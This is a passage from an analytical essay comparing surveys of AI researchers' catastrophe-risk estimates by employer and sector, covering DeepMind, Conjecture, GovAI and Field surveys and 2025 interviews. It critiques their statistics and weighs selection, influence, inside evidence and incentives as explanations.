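Clarke's view that several causes combined is the most convincing of the three, partly because effects on a probability can multiply. Aird was right that none of the candidates looks big enough alone. But if the wording, the menu and the choice of respondents each made the typical answer 80% higher in 2021 than in 2020, together they would make it almost six times as high, enough to explain nearly all of the difference between 5% and 30%. Nobody has measured these effects for this group. To do so, a pollster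 would have to randomly assign the two versions of the question to people from the same population.

### What this means for comparing employers

The two polls differ by 17 points on the mean and 20 on the median. Among the organisations respondents named in 2021, only MIRI clearly differed from the others by more than that. Even in the strongest case for a lab effect, the comparison of technical researchers at OpenAI and at the academic centres, the gap was only 16 points on Question 2.

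One employer's figure from one poll can't safely be compared with another employer's figure from a different poll. If someone had surveyed DeepMind's safety team with the 2020 menu and found a median of 10%, the gap between that and OpenAI's 26% in Bensinger's poll would look like a large difference between the two companies. But the gap could easily come from the question format, since the 2020 poll gave respondents a list of answers and Bensinger's gave them an empty box to fill in.

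Comparisons within a single poll are safer because everyone sees the same wording and format, but the invitation can still differ. A co-worker invited MIRI's staff, while people at OpenAI were invited by a message in a Slack channel. Anchoring may also affect employers differently, because people with settled views are harder to anchor and some employers may have more of them.

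## Later surveys that compare lab staff with other researchers

Nobody seems to have repeated Bensinger's 2021 poll, but other surveys have since covered staff at AI companies, some within a single company and some alongside academics and nonprofit staff. Of the four that are useful here, only one produced catastrophe estimates, and the company that ran it isn't a lab.

In *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022), eight members of DeepMind's alignment team rated arguments for expecting AI to end in disaster. The following April, Conjecture (2023), an AI safety start-up in London, asked its staff how likely AI was to cause human extinction. Around the same time, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked people at labs, universities and nonprofits what labs should do to reduce risk, in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*. *Why do Experts Disagree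 on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) compares safety researchers with other people who work on AI in universities and industry.

| Survey | Who answered | What they gave | Groups compared | Catastrophe estimates? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind alignment team, 2022 | 8 | Agreement with 43 arguments | None | No |
| Conjecture, 2023 | 23 | Probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment | None | Yes |
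| Schuett and colleagues, 2023 | 51 | Agreement with 50 safety practices | Labs, academia, civil society | No |
| Field, 2025 | 111 | Agreement with nine statements about AI | Safety researchers, academics, industry | No |

### Polls inside one company

The DeepMind team rated arguments by Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, who had published a list of 43 reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. The eight respondents marked each argument on a scale from "agree" through "unclear" to "disagree", and many added comments. They spoke only for themselves, not for DeepMind or the rest of its safety researchers.

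They mostly agreed with Yudkowsky about the dangers of AI. They thought that AI wouldn't stop at the human level, that a superintelligence with the wrong goals could easily take over, and that training a system towards a goal doesn't guarantee that it will pursue that goal.

The team disagreed with Yudkowsky more about strategy. He argued that somebody would have to carry out a "pivotal act", a large task done with a powerful AI that stops everyone else from building an AGI that destroys the world. The team agreed that the period of acute danger has to end somehow, but most of them didn't think a small group had to end it with one unilateral move. They also doubted that humanity needs the kind of plan they took Yudkowsky to have in mind. They disagreed with each other on several other points, including whether countries and companies could cooperate to avoid building AGI and whether weaker,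 narrower AI systems could help them do it.

None of these results is an estimate of the chance of catastrophe. Two people might agree that a misaligned superintelligence could easily take over, and both put the chance of a takeover at 90% if somebody builds one. If one thinks there is a 10% chance that anybody builds one and the other thinks 60%, their estimates for this kind of catastrophe are 9% and 54%, but they would give the argument the same rating.

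The team noticed that respondents often agreed with an argument as stated but disagreed about how much it added to the risk. Many of these answers ended up as "mostly agree", "unclear" or "mostly disagree". For example, Yudkowsky argues that discovering that a fairly capable system is planning to kill us doesn't tell us how to build a stronger one that isn't. Most of the comments accept this, but one respondent added that such a discovery would still massively change the conversation about AI risk among researchers, labs and the rest of the world. The team concluded that it should have collected separate scores for each statement and its implications.

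The results also don't identify the pessimists. The team sorted each row of ratings from agreement to disagreement, so the columns don't correspond to people, and readers can't tell whether the same two or three people agreed with nearly everything.

The post therefore only partly makes up for DeepMind's absence from the 2021 poll. At least eight people there took the standard arguments about misaligned AI seriously, which counts against the idea that DeepMind is missing from the results because its staff found the subject silly. Their disagreements with Yudkowsky suggest that they thought catastrophe less likely than he did. The only comment that mentions estimates directly also suggests this. One respondent rejected the claim that too few people understand the risks, arguing that anyone with a lower "p(doom)" (slang for a catastrophe estimate) basically has to reject it. But nearly everybody's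 estimate is lower than Yudkowsky's, and there is still no figure for DeepMind.

In a later review of the post, its author guessed that the pattern of agreement still held or had shifted somewhat towards disagreement, but hadn't rerun the survey. The author had hoped other groups would run it too. A few people asked for the template, but apparently nobody published results.

Rohin Shah, who helped Bensinger design the 2021 poll and now leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, has since told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that there is no particularly compelling argument that AI systems will end up with catastrophically wrong goals by default. He thinks the arguments make this outcome plausible enough to justify a lot of work on preventing it. Wiblin presents Shah's position as a minority view among people who work on AI safety. It is only one person's opinion, but Shah leads the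 team whose views are missing.

Conjecture did ask for numbers. Maris Sala ran the survey in April 2023 and received 23 responses from people across the company's teams. The company hasn't said how many people it employed at the time, so there is no response rate. Sala asked two questions:

- How likely is it that human inability to control future advanced AI will cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species?
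- How likely is it that AI will cause this in any way, including through people who deliberately use it to do harm?

| Question | Answers | Mean (%) | Median (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control only | 22 | 59 | 70 |
| Any cause involving AI | 22 | 71 | 80 |

Nobody answered either question with less than 10%, and most people gave more than 60%. The mean was below the median, unlike in the 2020 and 2021 polls, because here the less worried people were the minority.

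Conjecture staff gave estimates about as high as those from MIRI staff. The five MIRI respondents in 2021 also had a median of 70% on Question 2, the closest match to Conjecture's question about losing control. MIRI is a nonprofit and Conjecture is a company, so you can infer little about how worried an organisation's staff are from whether it is a company.

Comparing polls is risky, but Conjecture's question about losing control was nearly identical to the version that got a median answer of 10% in AI Impacts' 2023 survey of machine learning researchers. The wording therefore can't explain why Conjecture's figure was seven times as high. The obvious explanation is that people who think AI will probably kill everyone are much more likely to apply to a company like Conjecture.

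The question about all causes got the higher answer, as it should, since it includes everything in the other question. AI Impacts' broader version got the *lower* median, probably because each researcher saw only one version, while Sala's colleagues saw both questions and could make their answers consistent. (Sala reports that one employee gave a higher answer to the broader question and puts this down to a misunderstanding, but that is the only order that makes sense. Presumably the employee did the opposite.)

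Sala set no time limit, which some people complained about, but suspected that respondents were thinking of roughly this century. The answers also take account of whatever good Conjecture and other safety organisations might do, so the staff presumably thought the risk would be higher without that work.

### What should labs do?

Of these surveys, the one with the most lab staff covered safety practices, not probabilities. Jonas Schuett, who had worked on the 2020 poll, ran it with six colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI. They invited 92 people whom they considered leading experts and received 51 responses (55%) between 26 April and 8 May 2023.

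The survey included 50 statements about what "AGI labs" should do, such as testing models for dangerous capabilities or protecting themselves against spies. Twenty of the statements were optional. Respondents scored each one from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree) or answered "I don't know". The team had registered its analysis plan in advance, which Clarke and colleagues had not done in 2020.

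Twenty-five of the respondents worked at labs, more than four times as many as had named OpenAI in 2021. The term covered OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta. Of the 33 respondents who allowed the team to publish their names, 12 worked at a lab, with 11 at Google DeepMind, one at Anthropic and none at OpenAI. If the anonymous lab staff had similar employers, the lab responses mostly reflect the views of people at Google DeepMind, the one company missing from the 2021 results. The lab respondents were also specialists, such as Google DeepMind's Allan Dafoe, who had founded FHI's governance programme. The team chose people for their record in safety and governance, so an engineer who only trained models was unlikely to be invited.

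Almost all respondents agreed with almost all of the 50 statements, which received an average score of 1.39. Fewer than 5% of the ratings expressed disagreement. Schuett and colleagues thought the high agreement was partly because they had worded the statements abstractly. Respondents could support "appropriate safety restrictions", for example, without agreeing on what those restrictions should be. Some respondents had also just discussed the subject with one another at a workshop, which 21 of the people invited to take part attended three days before the survey closed.

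Schuett and colleagues reported that lab staff gave the practices a higher average score (1.54) than people in civil society (think tanks and nonprofits, 1.36) or academia (1.16). Both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001). The team suggested that people closer to the technology support these practices more strongly. The higher score among lab staff is surprising to anyone who suspects that labs resist safety measures, but the result is much weaker than it looks, for two reasons.

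The team compared lab staff and academics using a Mann–Whitney test. It pairs each score from one group with each score from the other and counts the pairs in which the first group's score is higher, with a tie counting as half. This count, U, can't exceed the number of pairs. If each person contributed a single average score, there would be 25 × 13 = 325 pairs. The published U is 325,295, about a thousand times as large.

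The team must therefore have compared individual ratings rather than people. With 50 practices to rate, 25 people produce up to 1,250 ratings and 13 people up to 650, which makes up to 812,500 pairs.

This matters because the test assumes that every rating is an independent piece of evidence. Somebody who likes to tick "strongly agree" will do so 40 or 50 times, and the test treats this one person's habit as 40 or 50 separate findings. A standard formula gives a rough idea of the damage:

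effective number of ratings = N / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here N is the number of ratings, m is the number each person gave, and r is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between people. Suppose 25 lab staff gave 45 ratings each and r is 0.2 (its true value is unknown). The 1,125 ratings then contain about as much information as 115 independent ones, and the margin of error is about three times what the test assumes. A fairer test would have used one average score per person.

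The U value for the comparison with civil society, 1,106,715, is even odder because it is more than the 812,500 pairs that 25 and 13 people could produce even if they all rated every practice. There was an error in either the calculation or the reporting.

The other, more basic reason is that the averages don't match the detailed results. Schuett and colleagues also published each sector's mean score for each of the 50 practices. Averaging these scores gives 1.42 for labs, 1.45 for academia and 1.34 for civil society, so academics gave slightly higher scores than lab staff overall. Academics gave the higher score on 28 practices and lab staff on 20, with two ties.

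Differences in who was included don't explain the mismatch between the text and the detailed breakdown. The text counts 13 academics and the breakdown only 11, but the missing two would need an average score of about −0.4 to bring the academic average down to 1.16, in a survey where hardly anyone disagreed with anything. Both count 25 lab staff, and giving more weight to the practices that more lab staff rated only raises their average from 1.42 to 1.44, still short of the text's 1.54. Unless the team used a weighting that they didn't describe, one set of figures is wrong. Outsiders can't find out which, because the team promised not to release the data on respondents' sectors, to protect their anonymity.

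The claim that lab staff support safety practices more than academics do is therefore unreliable. The scores for individual practices are more interesting, although none of the differences between sectors was statistically significant.

| Practice | Labs | Academia | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause development if a model shows sufficiently dangerous capabilities | 1.36 | 1.91 | 1.91 |
| Register large training runs with a state body | 0.87 | 1.64 | 1.00 |
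| Notify a state body before deploying a powerful model | 0.55 | 1.45 | 1.00 |
| Let researchers from other labs examine a model before deployment | 1.22 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Give independent researchers access to deployed models | 1.38 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Average of all 50, as published | 1.54 | 1.16 | 1.36 |
| Average of all 50, recalculated | 1.42 | 1.45 | 1.34 |

Lab staff were less keen than the others on stopping work and on involving governments, and keener on letting other researchers look at their models. These differences stand out partly because they fit the stereotype of companies that would rather regulate themselves, which is a good reason to be careful with them. Comparing two groups on 50 practices should produce two or three differences that pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. The groups are also so small that the team could easily have missed real differences, as they pointed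 out.

Even the biggest gaps are mostly between strong and milder support. The published counts for the statement about pausing imply that at least 21 of the 25 lab respondents agreed with it. Only two people in the whole survey disagreed, and both must have worked at labs.

These answers don't show how likely anyone thinks a catastrophe is, because people with very different estimates can all strongly agree that labs should test their models for dangerous capabilities. The statement about pausing might separate them a little better, but someone who is very worried could also give it a low score because they think one lab's pause would only help its rivals.

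### Industry, academia and safety researchers

Severin Field's survey came closer to measuring how worried people are, although it has no separate group for lab staff. Field emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses (about 10%). Most of those invited had published at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and about 100 were PhD students. Respondents chose the description that best fit their current work: academic researcher, industry engineer or researcher, or AI safety researcher. They then rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

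| Statement (shortened) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
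| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Safety researchers differed from the other two groups on most of these statements, while academics and industry staff were never more than half a point apart. On whether people overstate the risks, safety researchers and academics differed by 1.7 points, and academics and industry staff by 0.3. Industry staff were slightly more inclined than academics to call the risks overstated, but they were the least likely of the three groups to say that safety work wastes time.

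About 25 of the 111 respondents probably didn't state their occupation, because the percentages Field gives for each occupation fit a total of 86 people. The safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests that there were only seven of them, and the industry averages fit a group of 14. If answers within these groups were as spread out as in the whole sample, chance alone would produce a gap of 0.3 between academics and industry staff about 40% of the time, and the 1.7-point gap less than 0.1% of the time.

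The difference between safety researchers and everyone else may be a result of recruitment, though it isn't due to chance in a small sample. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded Field's survey, and people apply for a fellowship in AI safety because they think AI is dangerous. Seven people from one programme can't represent safety researchers at universities, let alone at DeepMind or OpenAI.

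The industry column doesn't measure the labs' opinion. Field didn't ask for employers, and "industry" meant any engineer or researcher working on AI outside a university, which would include a data scientist at a bank. Someone on a lab's safety team could have chosen either "industry" or "safety researcher", and the results don't show which. Unlike Bensinger's poll, Field's survey can't compare safety researchers at companies with those at universities, because its occupation options mix what people do with where they do it.

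Asking whether the risks are "overstated" is also a poor substitute for asking for a probability, because the answer depends on whose statements the respondent has in mind. Field mentions the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who puts it below 1%. A respondent who puts it at 10% could reasonably agree that the risks are overstated when thinking of Yampolskiy and disagree when thinking of LeCun.

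Field also asked respondents how well they knew certain ideas from AI safety, and found that the least worried tended to know them least. One idea was instrumental convergence, the claim that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying in operation. Sixty-three percent of respondents had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the arguments than from disagreement with them.

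The evidence for that is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that the risks are overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. The direction is unclear too, because people who find the subject implausible have little reason to read about it. Field did run a small experiment that could have helped, in which respondents read one of four short passages at random and rated the statements again. Their views barely moved. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, but the result gives no support to the idea that sceptics only need to hear the arguments. (Field, Douglas and Krueger also published interviews with AI researchers in 2025, which have more to do with the reasons for disagreement than with its size.)

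### Are there current estimates by sector?

No known poll from 2025 or 2026 breaks down catastrophe estimates by employer or sector. This includes the work of the Forecasting Research Institute, which has an expert panel.

In the biggest recent survey with respondents from several sectors, a University College London team asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in industry, academia and government in over 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" According to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, their answers were very different from the headlines about extinction. An open question like this can show what comes to mind first, but not how probable people think a catastrophe is. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will destroy humanity could still name disinformation, because it is already happening.

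The only published estimates of catastrophe risk from lab staff as a group still seem to be the six answers from people who named OpenAI in May 2021, more than five years ago.

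## Why risk estimates might differ by employer

The gap between OpenAI's and MIRI's answers in 2021 was too wide to be due to chance, but a one-time poll can't show what caused it. There are four obvious possible explanations. People may join organisations whose views they already share (selection). Colleagues may persuade each other after they join (influence). Lab staff may see evidence about AI that outsiders don't (inside evidence). Pay, reputation and loyalty may affect what people believe, or just what they are prepared to say (incentives).

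Any of these explanations could account for the same averages, but they differ on how a researcher's estimate would change after a move to a new employer. Suppose a researcher moves from a university group where the typical catastrophe estimate is 30% to a lab where it is 15%, and later leaves the lab.

| What explains the gap | Her estimate before she joins | While she works there | After she leaves |
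|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Already about 15% | Stays there | Stays there |
| Influence | 30% | Drifts towards 15% | Drifts towards her next colleagues' figure |
| Inside evidence | 30% | Changes when she sees the evidence | Stays at the new figure |
| Incentives | 30% | Falls to about 15%, perhaps only in public | Goes back up once she has nothing to lose |

Real cases would be less clear-cut. Evidence from inside the lab could raise her estimate as easily as lower it, and her old university colleagues should move the same way once the lab publishes it. Incentives can outlast the job, since a former employee who still holds shares gains when the company does well. If incentives affect only what she says, not what she believes, she would keep answering 30% in anonymous polls while sounding less worried in public.

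Researchers may also change employers because their risk estimates have changed. If a researcher's estimate rises to 40% while she works at a lab and she resigns because of it, she will already agree with her new colleagues when she joins a more worried organisation. Anyone who polled her only after the move would attribute that agreement to selection and miss whatever changed her mind at the lab.

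### Do worried people choose worried employers?

The argument about selection began with forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive, rather than estimates of risk. Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, compared public predictions that MIRI had collected. Among predictions made since 2000, the median date for human-level AI was about 18 years earlier for people working specifically on AGI than for other AI researchers. About 85% of the AGI researchers gave an earlier date than the median AI researcher.

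Grace considered three reasons why estimates might differ. People may be overoptimistic about their own projects, AGI researchers may be close enough to the work to see something others can't, or people who think AGI is near may be more likely to go into the field. She found it hard to imagine that this kind of selection played no part.

She then asked how each explanation would affect the pattern of predictions. Overoptimism might shorten everybody's timeline by the same proportion. Selection would make the AGI researchers' predictions look like those of the AI researchers with the shortest timelines. With expertise, well-informed people might avoid certain dates or give answers that are closer together. But these patterns look much alike on a graph, and all of them roughly fitted the data, so she couldn't tell which explanation was right.

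AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* develops this argument. People's views of AI depend partly on what they know and partly on other things, such as general optimism. If optimists are more likely to enter the field, its members will predict earlier dates for advances in AI than randomly chosen people with the same knowledge would. AI Impacts thought the bias was probably no bigger than the gap between the groups' predictions, and that it mostly affected the smaller, more specialised group.

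The same mechanism can produce a large gap in catastrophe estimates. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 AI researchers who all know the same facts, 100 put the risk at 50% and the other 900 put it at 5%, so the mean is 9.5%. One in five of the more worried researchers and one in a hundred of the others join a centre that studies AI risk. The centre's 29 staff then have a mean estimate of 36%, and the other 971 researchers have a mean of 8.7%. The gap is 27 points, although nobody has changed their mind. Nearly all of the distortion is in the centre's mean, as AI Impacts would expect.

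The people at the centre may still be right. Someone who studies the arguments and finds them convincing has a good reason to work on the problem, while someone who finds them weak will probably work on something else. That leaves few people who know the arguments well but aren't worried, so it is hard to find a good comparison group.

Selection can distort the comparison group too. If the forecasters who worry most about AI leave forecasting for AI safety, those who remain will look more sceptical as a group than their skill alone would explain. In the example, the departures lowered the larger group's mean by less than a point, but they would matter much more in a pool of fifty people.

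Survey results also depend on whom researchers choose to ask. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) acknowledges that everyone approached for an interview was already at least somewhat convinced that AI is an existential risk, so the sample left out people who doubted it. The sample also lacked anyone from MIRI, which many respondents criticised, because nobody there was available to answer.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) avoided this problem by inviting people who had published at leading AI venues, whatever they thought about risk. Its 2,778 respondents are a much better guide to the profession as a whole. But AI researchers are self-selected too, since someone who believed that AI would probably kill everyone might well have chosen another career.

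### What lab staff and academics said in 2025

Interviews give more direct evidence on labs and universities. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025. They asked whether AI systems will take over AI research, and whether this would lead to an intelligence explosion, in which AI builds better AI, faster each time, until the process no longer needs people.

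The team invited 182 people, and 25 (about 14%) took part. Seven worked at labs, four had left labs, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two were at nonprofits. The labs were OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. The team found seven participants through their papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement (AI improving itself) and eight through conference workshops. The other ten came through professional contacts and earlier participants, whom the team had asked to recommend people who might disagree with them.

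Most of the current lab researchers saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research through steady improvements to existing methods. Some of the academics agreed, while others saw major obstacles that only new ideas would overcome. As a group, the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth. The former lab researchers had mixed views.

There were many exceptions. One professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, while a PhD student doubted that current language models could produce a groundbreaking idea, partly because nobody can recognise one in advance. A researcher at a lab objected to the "all or nothing" picture of self-improvement and expected gradual change. Sixteen of the 25 interviews contained technical doubts about explosive growth. Only nine participants were academics, so at least seven of the doubters worked, or had worked, outside academia.

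Participants agreed more about the danger than about the speed. Twenty of the 25, including at least four of the nine academics, called automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

### How the participants explained the divide

Participants offered versions of all four explanations.

Every participant from a lab said that people there regularly discussed AI improving itself. One said that leaders brought up their worries unprompted and encouraged staff to think about them. Another said that even colleagues who didn't believe in AGI had these discussions, whereas academics couldn't because they might lose funding. Participants reported that people at their own institutions mostly thought as they did, which would happen whether workplaces influenced people's views or people with similar views ended up at the same workplaces.

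Academics described the opposite pressure. A professor said that colleagues take a lack of criticism as a sign that you don't know enough. A PhD student said that anyone who raises an intelligence explosion risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Field and colleagues link this scepticism to decades of failed promises about AI and to a peer review system that rewards finding fault.

A former lab researcher attributed the divide to experience, saying that people inside the labs remember what the systems were like two and four years earlier, as well as the mistaken arguments that progress would stall. Lab staff also said that "deep believers" often leave academia to join them. More sceptical participants pointed out that labs depend on investors, which gives them a reason to promise too much and exaggerate what their systems can do.

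Most people explain a disagreement in a way that flatters their own side, so their accounts are more credible when they don't. A lab researcher's praise for the openness of lab leaders is weak evidence, and so is a lab researcher's claim about what academics can't say. Stronger evidence comes from academics who describe pressure to be sceptical in their own departments, and from lab staff who concede that believers select themselves into labs. The interviews therefore support selection and social pressure as explanations better than they support inside evidence. The experience that the former lab researcher described was also partly public, because outsiders could watch AI systems improve between 2021 and 2025 too, though they saw the results later and less directly.

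The four people who had left labs are the closest thing to a test of whether inside evidence fully explains the difference between employers. If it did, they should still have seen a clear path, because they wouldn't have forgotten what convinced them. Their mixed views count slightly against that explanation. But some of them may have left because they already had doubts, or before the most persuasive results came in. Field and colleagues spoke to each person only once, so nobody knows what the four thought while they still worked at labs.

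### How far to trust the interviews

Field and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was small and not random. With 16 people, even a large gap between lab researchers and academics could be due to chance. For example, if six of the seven lab researchers and four of the nine academics had seen a clear path, randomly reassigning those ten answers among the 16 people would give the lab researchers at least six of them about one time in eight.

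The analysis also has weaknesses. Field alone worked out the categories from the transcripts, so no one checked whether a second reader would have sorted the answers the same way. For the charts that compare views by affiliation, the team had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, classify each participant's position.

The team published an example of the instructions it gave Claude, which included the type of organisation the participant worked for. This is a problem because, if the model associates labs with confidence about AI progress, it may read an ambiguous remark as confident when it comes from a lab researcher and as doubtful when it comes from a professor. The published example concerns whether labs would release their best systems, but the team adapted similar instructions for the other charts. It could easily have avoided the problem by leaving out the organisation.

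The interviews also produced no estimates of how likely a catastrophe is. The team asked how worried people were about automated research compared with other AI risks, and someone can rank it highest while thinking all the risks are small.

### Why the 2021 poll seems to point the other way

In 2021, OpenAI's staff gave lower mean risk estimates than respondents at the two academic centres, FHI and CHAI, although FHI's median was lower than OpenAI's. In 2025, the lab researchers took a rapid takeoff in AI more seriously than the academics did. These results may not mean that lab staff and academics reversed positions in four years.

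But the word "academic" refers to different people in the two cases. CHAI was set up to work on AI safety, and FHI had teams devoted to the dangers of AI, so people who dismissed the subject had little reason to apply to either. The academics interviewed in 2025 were mostly AI researchers at ordinary university departments, which don't require their staff to be worried about AI. Field's 2025 survey found a similar split. Safety researchers answered differently from the other groups, while other academics gave much the same answers as people in industry.

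The academics interviewed in 2025 weren't quite typical either. Many of them had written papers or attended workshops about AI that does research or improves itself, so they had probably thought about the subject more than most of their colleagues. One PhD student doubted that most AI researchers think about it at all. The gap between labs and academia as a whole may therefore be wider than it was in the interviews.

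The questions differed as well. Here are two invented researchers, with only the risk that comes through automated AI research:

| | Chance that AI automates AI research | Chance of catastrophe if it does | Chance of catastrophe this way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab researcher | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| Academic | 30% | 40% | 12% |

Field and colleagues would have recorded the lab researcher as taking automated research more seriously, but the same person would have looked less worried in Bensinger's poll.

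Selection can explain both results fairly easily. People who fear AI go to centres that study its dangers, people who think it will be powerful go to the companies building it, and people who do both have to decide whether working at one of those companies helps.

Incentives could also explain the differences, since a lab benefits if people think its systems are powerful and safe, and people paid to build AI have an interest in the risk being manageable. But people paid to work on AI safety have an interest in the risk being real, which could explain why staff at Conjecture, a company founded to work on safety, gave some of the highest estimates anywhere. Because incentives could explain almost any result, this explanation needs independent support.

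Inside evidence explains the 2021 results less well. Grace suggested that expertise might make a group's answers cluster more closely, and OpenAI's answers to Question 2 did. But MIRI's answers clustered about as closely around much higher estimates, so in at least one of these groups, members agreed for some reason other than knowing the truth.

### Watching people change jobs

Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's work on preparing for AGI until 2024, wrote one of the few accounts of leaving that deal with bias directly. In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, he says it is hard to be impartial about an organisation when you belong to it and work closely with its people every day. He had tried to be impartial but was sure there had been some bias. He also thought people were right to question policy ideas from industry because of the money involved.

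One person who had worked at a lab thought that influence and incentives both mattered. He doesn't seem to have written out of resentment, since Quartz reported that he called his role "essentially my dream job". But he was describing his policy analysis and gave no catastrophe estimate from before or after, so we can't tell from his account how large the bias was or in which direction. He also left because of restrictions on what he could publish. He considered some restrictions reasonable, but OpenAI's had become too much for him.

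Leaving a lab doesn't necessarily free people to speak. According to Obsolete's *End of an Era*, departing OpenAI employees had to sign lifetime non-disparagement agreements to keep their vested shares, which often made up most of their pay. The practice dated from at least 2019 and became public after an employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign and gave the details to the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper.

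These agreements were therefore in use in May 2021, when Bensinger wrote to people who had recently left OpenAI. Giving a probability isn't obviously disparagement, but Bensinger could see the names that some respondents gave, so a cautious former employee might have left the affiliation box empty or not replied. If incentives had lowered someone's estimate, it might have stayed low for years after they left.

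A better test would be to ask the same people for their estimates before they apply for a job, a year after they start and again after they leave. It would also need to include people who did not change jobs, because news about AI can shift everybody's estimate at once. The 2020 poll came closest, with a question about how respondents' view of the superintelligence scenario had changed since their first year in the field, but the answers relied on memory and the question did not account for changes of employer.

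Such a study could be small. If a new job shifts people's estimates by five points on average, and individual changes vary around that with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of ten points, which is a guess, then about 32 people who changed jobs would be enough to detect the shift by the usual statistical standards. Comparing two employers once would take about 226 people at each to detect a five-point difference, if answers were as spread out as those from the non-MIRI employers in 2021. That is around ten times as many people in total as answered the whole 2021 poll.

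The harder part would be anonymity, because in a field this small, colleagues know who has changed jobs.
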